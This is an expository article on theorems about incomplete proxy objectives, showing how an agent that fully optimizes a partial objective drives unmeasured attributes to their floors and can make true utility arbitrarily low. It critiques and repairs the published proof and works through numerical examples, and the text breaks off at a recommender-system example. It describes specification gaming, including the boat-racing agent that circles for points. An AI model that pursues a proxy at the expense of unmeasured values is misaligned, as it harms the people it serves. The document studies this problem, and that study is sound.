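# Theorems on incomplete proxies: when optimizing part of what we value makes the whole arbitrarily bad

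## What is an incomplete proxy, and how does the 2020 model describe one?

A proxy is an objective that a person can state or measure, and that an agent pursues in place of what the person wants. It is incomplete when it depends on only some of the things that matter to that person. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers study what happens when an agent pursues an incomplete proxy very hard, and some of their results are theorems.

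In the early 2000s, the British government set targets for how long new outpatients could wait for an appointment. Bristol Eye Hospital met them, but its clinical director told a committee of MPs that it had done so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments for existing patients. *Targets blamed for blindness* (BBC News, 2003) reported that the hospital cancelled more than 1,000 appointments a month and that 25 people were said to have lost some or all of their sight, though that figure is a claim rather than a measured effect. New and existing patients needed the same clinic hours, but the target counted only the new ones. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in English health care, describes the assumption behind such targets as synecdoche, taking a part to stand for the whole.

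Two researchers at Berkeley turned this kind of story into mathematics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked under what conditions an agent that fully optimizes an incomplete proxy is bound to make the person worse off, and they proved that under certain conditions the damage has no limit. (The paper belongs to the 2020 proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, hence "the 2020 model".)

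### Why objectives come out incomplete

Writing everything down would fix an incomplete proxy, but people can't do it. Economists and legal scholars have spent decades studying why, because anyone who hires someone else to do a job has the same problem. A complete contingent contract between a principal (who wants something done) and an agent (who does it) would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall well short of this ideal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Even this simple contract leaves out conditions that both parties intend, such as that the supplier needn't deliver if a hurricane wipes out the crop and the buyer needn't pay if the peas are rotten.

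Some gaps in contracts are oversights, since nobody can imagine every circumstance that bears on a deal. The parties leave other gaps knowingly, because thinking through and drafting a clause would cost more than it seems likely to save, or because the clause would need expensive evidence and invite disputes. Some terms are unworkable because no court could verify them or nobody can describe them without ambiguity. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that each of these gaps has a counterpart in the design of AI systems, where the reward function (the rule that scores the system's behaviour) serves as the contract. Designers also overlook things and try to save engineering time, and the counterpart of an unverifiable clause is a reward that no known technique can get a system to learn. People also leave contracts open on purpose when they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, much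 as a designer may release a system with a rough objective and plan to revise it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

The same argument applies to today's language models. A complete contract with a language model would need to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that the space of outputs is too large for anyone to work through.

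The simplest reason a proxy may be incomplete is that some of what we value is hard to measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), a commentary on the 2020 model, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of health, which depends on many factors that are hard to measure. Steps are easy to count, so people track steps. Neth considers limits on measurement the main justification for studying incomplete proxies.

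The analogy with contracts is imperfect, because the pea contract has two gaps and the 2020 model describes only one of them, the rotten peas. The buyer cares about quality as well as weight, but the contract specifies only weight, so a whole dimension of value is missing. The other gap is the hurricane, an event for which the contract has no clause, and the model contains no unforeseen events. The literature on contracts therefore gives good reason to think that people leave things out, but weaker reason to think that what they leave out always takes the form the model assumes.

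### The model, piece by piece

The 2020 model starts with a person who values L attributes of the world. An attribute is a feature that comes in amounts and that the person values, whether or not it is practical to measure. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s_1, ..., s_L), one for each attribute, and the world begins in some state s(0). In a crude version for the eye hospital, L = 2 and the attributes are how promptly the clinic sees new patients and how much follow-up care existing patients get.

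True utility, U, assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for better states. In the model, U must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the state never makes it jump, and strictly increasing in each attribute, so that adding a little to one attribute while holding the others fixed always raises it. Things the person dislikes can enter as their opposites (clean air in place of pollution), but the second condition excludes any attribute of which a person could have enough or too much. U can otherwise be arbitrarily complex and need not be a simple sum. The theorems require only that U exists, so nobody has to be able to write it down.

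The model also limits resources through a function C, which in effect measures how far over budget a state is. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C is continuous too, and it rises strictly in every attribute, so more of anything the person values uses up more resources. When C(s) is below zero, an agent can raise one attribute for a while without lowering another. Once C(s) reaches zero, any increase in one attribute requires a decrease in another, as when the hospital added new appointments by cutting follow-ups. Much depends on the assumption that every attribute uses up resources, which is not obviously true of the real world, where increasing some good things makes others easier to achieve.

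Each attribute also has a floor, b_i, the lowest value it can take. A clinic, for example, cannot offer fewer than zero follow-up appointments. Other floors may be much lower, since a river can get very dirty. U and C are also defined for imaginary states below the floors. This technicality matters because the theorem's main condition depends only on U and C, not on where the floors are.

The person picks J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L, and gives the agent a proxy utility function that depends only on those J. The theorems require the proxy, like U, to be continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute it covers. The remaining attributes are called the unmentioned attributes. Changing them doesn't affect the proxy's value, so an agent can reduce them without lowering it. J may be as large as L − 1, so a proxy that covers 99 attributes out of 100 is still incomplete.

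Last, the agent. It moves the state along a continuous path, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write the position at time t as the starting state plus all the movement so far:

s(t) = s(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(u) du,

where f is the speed and direction of change at each moment. Every state along the way must be possible. The agent must also optimize completely: as time goes on, the proxy has to approach the highest value that any possible state would give it, or grow without limit if there is no such value. (Strictly, the proxy has to keep coming back as close as one likes to that value, and has to settle there if that can be done.)

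The model makes no other assumptions about the agent. The agent may take an indirect path, and the definition allows it to lower the proxy for a time. Because the model treats the agent as a black box, a result that holds for every such path applies equally to a simple hill-climber and a brilliant planner. This generality means that the model describes where full optimization leads but not how long it takes, so a process that takes a week looks the same as one that takes a million years.

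### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out uncertainty, so the state and the effects of the agent's moves are definite. Neth suggests adding uncertainty by reading each s_i as the expected amount of an attribute rather than the actual amount, though this loses any concern the person may have about how attributes vary together. In the basic version, the proxy also never changes, and the agent never learns anything about U.

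The model has no rivals or natural disasters, so the agent causes every change in the world. Neth grants that outside forces could in principle stop an agent from reducing the unmentioned attributes to their minimum, but thinks it unwise to count on this, since the interference would have to push in the right direction every time. The model also assumes a single person with settled preferences. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences, the limits of human rationality and the problem of combining many people's preferences to future work. Finally, the model treats an AI system as something that maximizes a utility function, and philosophers disagree about whether this is right.

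The model also covers only one kind of faulty proxy, the kind that leaves attributes out. Neth describes two others. A proxy may include every attribute but weight them badly, like the plain sum x + y when the person values an unequally weighted sum of the two. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that depend on every attribute and can still be disastrous. Or a proxy may measure something the person doesn't care about because it is thought to correlate with something they do. A well-known AI failure looks more like this last kind. OpenAI rewarded a system with points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to score well by circling around the targets without finishing the race. If the designers wanted a good race and didn't care about points as such, then points were a correlate of what they wanted, and the 2020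 model fits the case only loosely.

### A world with two attributes

Neth gives an example small enough to check by hand. A person cares about two attributes, x and y (happiness and beauty, say), and true utility is their sum, x + y. The constraint is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

or, in the form the model uses, C(x, y) = 2^x + 2^y − 20 ≤ 0. Both floors are at zero.

Because of the powers of two, each further unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the one before. Raising x from 0 to 1 uses 1 of the 20 units in the budget, while raising it from 3 to 4 uses 8. On a graph, the possible states fill the area under a curve that bulges outward and runs from about (0, 4.25) to about (4.25, 0).

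The best state for the person is an even split, with x = y = 3.32 and a true utility of log₂ 100, or 6.64. This is because the sum x + y equals the base-2 logarithm of the product 2^x × 2^y. The constraint limits 2^x + 2^y to at most 20, and two positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so 2^x = 2^y = 10.

Suppose now that nobody can measure beauty, and the agent receives a proxy that counts only x. Lowering y makes room for more x, so the agent pushes y to its floor of zero. There 2^y = 1, which leaves 19 for happiness, so x is log₂ 19, or about 4.25. The true utility is also about 4.25, since y adds nothing. The proxy is at its maximum, but the person's true utility is about 2.4 units below the best possible.

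### Closed, bounded and compact sets

The theorem rests on one idea from mathematical analysis, which is easier to see in pictures than in symbols. Imagine a set of states as a field on a map. The set is closed if it includes its own edge, as when the owner of the field also owns the fence line. A disk with its rim is closed; take away the rim and it isn't. The set is bounded if some large enough box would hold all of it. A disk is bounded, and a strip that runs on to the horizon is not. For sets of points in ordinary space, of any finite number of dimensions, compact means closed and bounded together. (Mathematicians have a more general definition, but it comes to the same thing here.)

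Compact sets matter because a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a compact set that contains at least one point. We can think of the function as the height of the ground over the field, with no sudden cliffs. If the field has an end in every direction and includes its fence line, some spot is at least as high as every other. Without the fence line, there may be no highest spot, because the ground can slope upward all the way to the edge. An endless field may also have no highest spot, because the ground can climb forever or rise more and more gently towards a height it never reaches.

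The two-attribute example shows that last possibility if we remove the floors. With floors at zero, the possible states form a compact set, so x has a maximum, the 4.25 at the corner. Without floors, y can fall indefinitely, and 2^y approaches zero without reaching it. So x can approach log₂ 20, about 4.322, but no state attains it, and the proxy has no best state. Lowering y from 0 to −5 raises x by about 0.07, and lowering it from −5 to −10 raises x by a further 0.002.

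If we ignore the floors, the states with a true utility of at least 4 lie between the straight line x + y = 4 and the arc. Neither attribute can exceed 4.33, so neither can fall below −0.33 without bringing the sum under 4. The set is therefore bounded. It is also closed, because both constraints allow equality, so it is compact. The same reasoning works for any utility level u. This is the theorem's compactness condition, which requires that for every u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility at least u form a closed and bounded set, even without the floors. On the set for u = 4, the proxy does have a maximum where the line meets the arc, with x at about 4.26 and y at about −0.26.

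## What does the theorem say, and why is it true?

In the two-attribute example, the agent pushed beauty to its floor because beauty did not count towards its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved two theorems about this pattern. Theorem 1 shows that if the agent's path settles at some state, all the unmentioned attributes end at their floors. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which full optimization must leave the person with low true utility, provided the floors are low enough.

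### Unmentioned attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 covers any proxy that omits at least one attribute and is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes. If the agent fully optimizes such a proxy and the state of the world converges to a final state, s(∞), then every omitted attribute k has the value b_k in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the path settles at a state where some unmentioned attribute k is still above its floor. Lower k by a small amount ε, small enough to stay above the floor. The constraint function C rises strictly with every attribute, so this step takes C below zero and frees some resources. C is also continuous, so the freed resources will pay for a small increase δ in some attribute j that the proxy does count. The result is a new state,

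s′ = s(∞) − ε·e_k + δ·e_j,

where e_k stands for one unit of attribute k and e_j for one unit of j. This state is possible. It also has a higher proxy score than s(∞), since the proxy rises with j and does not depend on k. But the agent optimizes completely, so its score approaches the highest that any possible state would give. By continuity s(∞) must have that highest score, and no possible state can beat it. So k can't have been above its floor.

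The rest of this section relies on the same exchange of a little less k for a little more j. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes how many papers it publishes. Because time is limited, the department can always publish a little more by making each paper a little less significant, and it has no reason to stop until significance is as low as it can go.

A path need not converge, because an agent can move forever among states that tie for the best score. Neth considers only paths that converge, and assumes that the possible states, floors included, form a compact set, which guarantees that a best state exists. Without that assumption there may be no best state, because if the resources an attribute requires level off as it grows, it may be able to grow without limit. The compactness condition rules this out. True utility rises with every attribute, so every possible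 state is at least as good for the person as the one with everything at its floor. If that bottom state has utility u, the condition makes the set of states within the budget with utility at least u compact, and this set contains every possible state. The unmentioned attributes then approach their floors even if the path never converges, because any state the path keeps returning to must be one of the best-scoring ones.

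The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't use true utility, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers a proxy that merely correlates with what the person wants. Suppose the person cares only about x, and the agent maximizes y because the two have tended to go together. If both use up resources, then x is an unmentioned attribute, and fully optimizing y drives x to its minimum. This happens however strong the correlation was beforehand, because lowering x frees resources for y.

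None of this shows that the outcome is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that it may not even be suboptimal, and Neth gives a case where it is the best possible. Let the constraint be 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, let neither attribute go below zero, and let true utility be x + 2y. The agent receives a proxy that counts only y. The agent lowers x to zero, where x still uses 8 of the 20 units, and uses the remaining 12 on y, which reaches log₂ 12, or about 3.58. True utility is then about 7.17. The person would also have set x to zero, because at any given level x uses eight times as many units as y and is worth half as much.

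So to conclude from Theorem 1 that proxies are harmful, we must also assume that it is bad for all the attributes the proxy omits to be at their minimum values. Theorem 2 is an attempt to specify when this assumption holds.

### For every level, a low enough floor

The theorem's conclusion uses the term u-costly. A problem is u-costly, for a given utility level u, if every path that fully optimizes the proxy brings true utility to u or lower. The precise definition has two parts, to match the two ways in which an agent can optimize completely. If the proxy score settles at its highest value, true utility must settle at u or below. If the score only keeps coming back towards its highest value, true utility need only keep coming back to u or below. (The 2020 definition speaks of the limit of true utility, which may not exist if the agent drifts among tied states. Neth uses the limit superior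 instead, which asks only that true utility should not keep rising above u by any fixed margin.)

Theorem 2 then states that the compactness condition holds if and only if the following does:

for every level u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that leaves something out, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that the problem is u-costly whenever b_k < B.

B comes after u in the order of the quantifiers, so it may depend on u. If u is −100, there is a threshold B such that any problem whose floor for k lies below B will end at a utility of −100 or worse. If u is −1,000,000, the threshold is lower. The theorem therefore doesn't supply a single problem in which true utility falls below every level.

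"Arbitrarily low" describes a family of problems with the same U and C but lower and lower floors. Within the model, each problem has fixed floors, so true utility can't go below its value in the state where everything is at its floor. Often each problem also has a single fixed outcome.

In the two-attribute example, U is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and the proxy counts only x. Take u = 6. The states within budget that give the person a true utility of at least 6 lie between the points (2, 4) and (4, 2), so none of them has y below 2, and the threshold is B = 2. The floor of y is zero, which is below the threshold, so the problem is 6-costly. A person who starts at (3, 3), with a true utility of 6, cannot make a lasting gain, and their utility drops to 4.25.

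Now take u = 4. The threshold is about −0.26, and the floor of zero is above it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the person ends at 4 or lower. Neth makes this point with a person who starts at (2, 2), where true utility is 4. The agent pushes y to zero as before, and the person ends up a quarter of a unit better off. To guarantee an outcome of −100 or worse, the floor of y would have to be below about −104.3.

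Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell name the low floor as one of two key criteria in their theorem, but a few lines later they write that the agent's sequence of states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", which is true of the family of problems but not of any one problem in it. The commentary in *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), an earlier version of the same proofs, names compactness as the only key criterion, although the floor was already in the theorem. Later summaries also tend to omit the floor. Cross and colleagues say the result gives conditions under which leaving out one attribute always ends in catastrophe. That is fair if the conditions include the floors, but someone who read only the summary would be unlikely to guess that they do.

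Whether a floor is low enough to allow a terrible outcome depends on what the person cares about as well as on the number. A floor of zero may be mild for follow-up appointments or beauty, but it isn't for food. If true utility drops steeply as an attribute approaches zero, the outcome may become terrible before the attribute reaches zero, and then a floor of zero is low enough.

### Why the best scores go with low utility

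In the forward direction of Theorem 2, the compactness condition implies the damage. The version below differs slightly from the published one, for a reason that matters later.

Given a utility level u, we call a state acceptable if it is within the budget and gives the person utility of at least u, whether or not it respects the floors. By the compactness condition, the acceptable states form a closed and bounded set, so if there are any, attribute k has a lowest value among them. Let B be that value. If there are no acceptable states, B can be any number. Now suppose that the floor of k is below B.

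If no acceptable state respects all the floors, then every possible state has a utility below u and there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise, the acceptable states that do respect them form a compact set too, and the proxy, being continuous, has a highest score m on that set. Let a be a state that achieves it. The agent can't score higher than m on its proxy while leaving the person with at least u.

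In state a, attribute k is at least B and therefore above its floor, so the agent can make the exchange from Theorem 1. It lowers k a little, uses the freed resources to raise a proxy attribute j, and reaches another possible state with a score above m. That state can't be acceptable, because m is the highest score of any acceptable state, so the person's utility there is below u. The same is true of every possible state with a score above m.

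The agent's score must get arbitrarily close to its highest possible value, which is above m, so the score eventually passes m. If the score converges to that value, it stays above m from some point on, and true utility stays below u. If the score only keeps returning towards that value, true utility repeatedly falls below u. In both cases, the problem is u-costly.

In the two-attribute example, suppose u = 4 and y cannot fall below −1. The best-scoring acceptable state is where the line x + y = 4 meets the arc, at x ≈ 4.260. Lowering y from there to −1 frees about a third of a unit of resources, enough to raise x to 4.285, but true utility falls to about 3.285. The agent is maximizing x, and it can gain this last 0.025 only in states where the person's utility is below 4.

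In their proof, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first fix the floors of all attributes except k. They then take the best-scoring acceptable state under those floors and require b_k to be low enough for the exchange to start from there. This is valid, but B may then depend on the proxy and the other floors. If we instead take the lowest value of k over all acceptable states, then for each level u and attribute k, a single B works for every incomplete proxy that omits k and every choice of the other floors.

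It also follows that a low enough floor on any one unmentioned attribute is enough to bring the person down to u or lower. Neth restates the theorem for "some" unmentioned feature, but the 2020 theorem uses "every", and the proof supports that stronger claim. Suppose a proxy leaves out ten attributes, and nine of them have floors so high that they can hardly fall. If the tenth can fall far enough, the person still ends up at u or lower.

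### What the proof needs

Each step of the forward proof leans on a different assumption.

| Step | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Attribute k has a lowest value among the acceptable states | The compactness condition |
| The proxy has a highest score among the acceptable states that respect the floors | The compactness condition, and a continuous proxy |
| There is room to lower k | A floor for k below B |
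| Lowering k frees resources | C rises strictly in k |
| The freed resources pay for more of j | C is continuous |
| The exchange raises the score | The proxy rises strictly in j and does not depend on k |
| The agent's score passes m | Complete optimization |

This table omits the model's assumption that true utility rises in every attribute. The forward proof never uses it. The proof doesn't use the continuity of U either, except that the compactness condition already requires the sets of acceptable states to be closed.

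This makes the forward direction more general than the model it comes from. The model excludes attributes of which a person can have too much, but the proof works without this restriction. Suppose a person wants x and y both to be exactly 3 and dislikes any departure from that, with U = −(x − 3)² − (y − 3)², and suppose the constraint is x + y ≤ 10. The states with a utility of at least u fill a disk around (3, 3), or the part of it that lies within the budget, so the compactness condition holds. If the proxy counts only x and y cannot go below −100, the agent ends at x = 110 and y = −100, where true utility is −22,058.

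The proof does require the constraint to rise with k. If lowering k freed no resources, the agent would gain nothing by lowering it, and the proof would fail at the exchange step. This would happen if the attribute took no resources to maintain, or if it helped increase the proxy attributes.

An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper complained that the results depend heavily on assumptions of strict increase that the paper barely discusses. This is right for the constraint and the proxy. The reviewer also restated the theorems in plain prose, and in that form Theorem 2 is close to a tautology: moving arbitrarily far must make utility arbitrarily low unless there is some way to move arbitrarily far without making it arbitrarily low.

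This objection is partly right. The compactness condition comes close to assuming that all distant states within the budget are bad for the person, so it is unsurprising that an agent which goes to one does harm. But the condition doesn't explain why the agent would go there. An agent that maximized true utility in the same world would avoid distant states. The exchange argument supplies the reason, since it shows that an agent can always raise an incomplete proxy by reducing k further. The theorem therefore has content, even though its proof is short and the idea behind it is simple.

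### Gaps in the published converse

The "if and only if" in Theorem 2 means that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell claim their compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If the condition fails, then the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy, because for some level u and some unmentioned attribute k, no threshold B works. This claim is correct if B is read in the right way, but the published proof of it has gaps.

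That proof starts from a level u for which the set of acceptable states isn't compact. The set is closed because U and C are continuous, so it must be unbounded. It therefore contains an infinite sequence of states, each giving the person at least u, along which some attribute k goes to plus or minus infinity. The plan is to find a proxy that rises without limit along this sequence and to send the agent through the states in order. The agent would then optimize completely while true utility kept returning to u or higher.

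To get from one state in the sequence to the next, the agent first lowers each attribute to the smaller of its two values and then raises the ones that need raising. C rises with every attribute, so this path never violates the constraint. If k goes to plus infinity, the proxy can be k itself. If k goes to minus infinity, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave k out and build a proxy on all the other attributes. They first give each state in the sequence the score −s_k, which grows as k falls. They then use Tietze's extension theorem to extend these scores to every other combination of attribute values.

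Tietze's theorem guarantees that a continuous function on a closed set of points extends to a continuous function on the whole space. But the extension may dip between the points, and Theorem 2 requires a proxy to be strictly increasing. The set of points may also not be closed, in which case Tietze's theorem doesn't apply. Suppose U is x + 2^y, with the constraint from the two-attribute example. As y falls without limit, true utility stays above 4 while x rises towards 4.322. The construction assigns scores that grow without limit as x approaches 4.322, and no continuous function on the whole space can do that.

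Extending a function so that it stays strictly increasing is harder than extending it continuously. *Extending Utility Functions on Arbitrary Sets* (Chebotarev, 2022) shows that a function on part of a space extends to a strictly increasing function on the whole, continuous or not, only if it is "gap-safe increasing". This can be a stricter requirement than being strictly increasing where it is already defined. For example, let f(x) be x for negative numbers and x − 1 for numbers from 1 upwards, and leave it undefined in between. This function is strictly increasing wherever it is defined. But a value at 0.5 would have to be at least 0, to exceed all the values to its left, and also less than f(1), which is 0, so no strictly increasing extension exists.

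Leopoldo Nachbin proved a version of Tietze's theorem that preserves order. *Normally preordered spaces and utilities* (2011) gives a form of it that extends continuous functions from compact sets and keeps them weakly increasing, meaning that they never fall but may stay flat. This version doesn't fill the gap either, because the proxy has to be strictly increasing and a sequence that runs off to infinity isn't compact.

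Strictly increasing and continuous proxies with a prescribed behaviour exist, but constructing one takes work. Cross and colleagues needed several pages to construct and check one for a different theorem. Their proxy had to reach its maximum over a bounded set of possible states at a single chosen state on the set's edge. They built a surface that touches the set only at that state, and on which no point has at least as much of every attribute as another point. They then defined a state's score by how far one must slide along the diagonal, changing all the attributes equally, to reach the surface.

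The published converse has another gap. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a single zig-zag path in a world without floors, where some attribute may fall without limit. But every problem in the model has floors, and if they are fixed, such a path eventually falls below one of them. The converse requires a family of problems, each with its own floors, in which b_k is arbitrarily low and the person still does well.

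The NeurIPS reviewers did not mention any of this in their published comments. The first two wrote that the paper seemed correct. The third read the short proofs, skimmed the long ones, and thought the results were sound. The fourth thought the proofs appeared correct, without having checked them in detail, but did not believe the paper's higher-level claims.

### The threshold must not depend on the other floors

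To repair the converse, we first have to settle what B may depend on. The published forward proof fixes the other floors and then finds B. If we read the whole theorem that way, letting B change with the other floors, the converse is false, as an example with three attributes shows.

Let the attributes be x, y and z, with

C = z + max(x, y) + 0.1(x + y) ≤ 0,

U = 2z + (x + y)/2,

and a proxy that counts only z. Both functions are continuous and rise strictly in every attribute. One can think of x and y as two services that share a piece of equipment, which has to be big enough for whichever service is larger. Cutting one service alone then saves very little, and cutting both saves a lot.

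Everything starts at zero. If the agent lowers x by one unit and leaves y alone, the larger of the two stays at zero, so only 0.1 units of resources become free. The agent turns them into 0.1 units of z, and the person gains 0.2 from the added z but loses 0.5 from the drop in x. If the agent instead lowers both x and y by one unit, it frees 1.2 units of resources. The person then gains 2.4 from the added z and loses 1 from the drop in x and y.

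These differences add up as the floors fall. If the floor of y is 0 and the floor of x is −100, the agent takes both attributes to their floors, z reaches 10, and true utility is 20 − 50 = −30. If both floors are −100, z reaches 120 and true utility is 240 − 100 = 140. The floor of x is the same in both problems, but the first outcome is well below the starting point and the second is far above it.

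As long as the floor of x (b_x) is no higher than the floor of y (b_y), the person ends up with exactly 0.3·b_x − 1.7·b_y. For any fixed b_y, this goes to minus infinity as b_x falls, so there is always a threshold for b_x that makes the outcome as bad as we like. The threshold depends on b_y, and no single one works for every b_y. For an outcome of zero or worse, b_x must be 0 or lower when b_y is 0, about −567 or lower when b_y is −100, and about −5,667 or lower when b_y is −1,000.

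For every other incomplete proxy in this world, too, we can push true utility below any given level by lowering the floor of one unmentioned attribute far enough while holding the other floors fixed. But the compactness condition fails, because true utility keeps increasing if x and y fall together while z rises to use up the freed resources, so the set of acceptable states is unbounded. If we read the theorem as letting B depend on the other floors, then its conclusion is true here but its condition is false, and the "if and only if" fails.

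On the stricter reading, a single B must work whatever the other floors are. The example is then not a counterexample, because no such B exists for the proxy z. The forward direction still holds, because the B in the proof above depends only on u and k. The wording of the 2020 theorem, which doesn't mention the other floors, is compatible with this reading.

### A short repair

Once the order of the quantifiers is settled, a proxy that counts a single attribute is enough to prove the converse. There is no function to extend, so the proof doesn't need Tietze's theorem.

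Suppose the compactness condition fails at level u, so the acceptable states form an unbounded set. Suppose first that some attribute k falls without limit along a sequence of these states. Pick any other attribute j and let the proxy be s_j alone, which is continuous and strictly increasing. Choose one state from the sequence. Set the floor of j at or below its value in that state, and the floor of every other attribute at exactly its value there.

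In the problem we have just built, the agent can take every attribute except j to its floor and then raise j as far as the budget allows. It can raise j at least to its level in the chosen state, because that state is itself possible. So the person ends up with at least as much of every attribute as in the chosen state. True utility rises with every attribute, so it is at least u, and the problem is not costly at the level u − 1. We can build such a problem from any state in the sequence, and k falls without limit along it. So no B works for the level u − 1, because for any B there is a problem with b_k below B in which the person ends up with at least u.

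In the remaining case, no attribute falls without limit among the acceptable states. Since the set is unbounded, some attribute j must rise without limit while all the others stay above fixed levels. This is possible only if j can grow forever within the budget. We take s_j as the proxy and set the floors of the other attributes anywhere below those levels, however low. The zig-zag path of the published proof then stays above the floors, and true utility keeps returning to u or higher, so again no B works for the level u − 1.

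This repair needs the assumption that true utility rises with each attribute, which the forward direction did not use. The assumption lets us infer "at least as much utility" from "at least as much of every attribute". The repair also proves the theorem as the 2020 paper words it, with a threshold for every unmentioned attribute. Neth's restatement requires a threshold only for some unmentioned attribute, which makes the converse a stronger claim that needs a separate argument when there are more than two attributes.

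An example from Neth illustrates the repair. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. A unit of x always trades for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the person gains every time the agent lowers x to raise y. If x can go no lower than −100, the agent raises y to 105 and true utility is 110, and a lower floor would raise true utility further.

But incomplete proxies can still be unsafe when compactness fails. Under the same constraint and true utility, an agent whose proxy counts only x pushes y to its floor. If that floor is −100, x reaches 105 and true utility is −95, and true utility falls by another unit for every unit the floor is lowered. The converse guarantees only that at least one incomplete proxy escapes the theorem's conclusion, and the person choosing a proxy may not know which one.

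## How far does true utility fall in worked examples?

Theorem 2 shows that a low enough floor will reduce the person's true utility to any given level. It doesn't specify how low the floor has to be or how much the proxy gains as true utility falls, so we need numerical examples.

### Lowering the floor

In the two-attribute example, with its constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, the agent takes y to its floor, b, and spends whatever is left on x. So the outcome is

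x = log₂(20 − 2^b), with a true utility of b + log₂(20 − 2^b).

The best the person could have had is 6.64, whatever the floor.

| Floor of y | Proxy (x) at the end | True utility at the end | Shortfall from 6.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.36 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | 12.32 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 | 102.32 |

The proxy barely moves, since happiness (x) stays below 4.322 however far beauty (y) falls. Lowering y from −10 to −100 raises x by only 0.00007. An agent that counts only happiness will still make this change, even though it loses more than a million units of beauty for each unit of happiness gained.

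This also makes the loss almost impossible to detect from the proxy score. Someone who saw only x would read 4.25 in the first world and 4.32 in the last, which is less than 2 percent higher even though the last world is about 100 units worse.

Most of the damage in the lower rows comes from the agent pursuing gains so small that hardly anyone would bother with them. Suppose the agent lowers y one unit at a time, starting from zero, and stops when the next step would add less than 0.001 to x. It stops at y = −6, where true utility is about −1.68, even if the floor is at −100. That is still a bad result for the person, but the loss is limited. In this example, the loss can grow without limit only if the agent keeps pursuing ever smaller gains, as it does under the theorem's assumption of complete optimization.

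Neth calls the shortfall in the last column the ideal proxy loss, and compares it with what one would have to give up to find out and maximize what one really values. Doing so is worthwhile if it takes less than the ideal proxy loss. Here the person should give up as much as 2.40 units to bring beauty into the objective if its floor is zero, and as much as 102 if its floor is −100. But these limits depend on how far the unmeasured attribute can fall, and people tend not to know that about things they don't measure.

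True utility falls to exactly zero when the floor on beauty, b, satisfies b + log₂(20 − 2^b) = 0. This is a quadratic equation in 2^b, and the relevant solution is 2^b = 10 − √99, or about 0.050, so b is about −4.32. Zero is significant here only because it is the utility of the state (0, 0). If the floor is any lower than −4.32, the person must end up worse off than in that world with no happiness and no beauty.

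The same steps work for any level u up to the maximum of 6.64. The agent must leave the person below u if the floor is lower than

B = log₂(10 − √(100 − 2^u)).

For very low levels this is close to u − 4.32, because x can contribute at most 4.32 to the total.

### Where the person starts

Whether the agent harms a person also depends on where that person starts. With the floor at zero, the agent helps a person who starts at (2, 2) and harms one who starts at (3, 3), though both end in the same state. Neth measures this separately as the actual proxy loss, which is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the final state. The loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). The person who starts at (2, 2) gains a little, but still ends with true utility 2.40 below that of the best possible state.

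It helps to follow the two people along the way. At (2, 2) the world uses 8 of its 20 units. If the agent spends the other 12 first, x rises to 4 and true utility to 6. Only then does it have to lower y, and by the time y reaches zero the person has lost 1.75 of the 2 units gained. From (3, 3) there are only 4 unused units, which take x to 3.58 and true utility to 6.58, just short of the maximum, before the long slide to 4.25. Both people would see the agent do well at first. (The model doesn't fix the order, so an agent could also start by running y down, and then the early improvement might never appear.)

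So the improvement comes from the unused resources. If the floor is zero and the person starts on the arc, where the whole budget is in use, x + y is at least 4.25, and it equals 4.25 only at the two corners. From any other point on the arc, fully optimizing x makes the person worse off.

A lower floor turns gains into losses. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on AI alignment, summarized the 2020 result as a comparison with not using the AI system at all, and listed sufficiently small minimum values as the first condition for the system to do worse. How small is sufficient depends on the start:

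| Start | True utility at the start | The agent does harm if the floor of y is below |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | −0.26 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −2.31 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −4.32 |

People who start with little can use a cruder proxy without ending up worse off, at least if the floor isn't too low. Once the floor drops to −10, all four of them lose.

### A content recommender with four attributes

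Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that ranks posts or videos for users. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement (such as meaningful interactions), the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen.

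Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort and money, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers use ad revenue and engagement quality as the proxy. The platform starts with a chronological or random ranking, so diversity and well-being are initially high.

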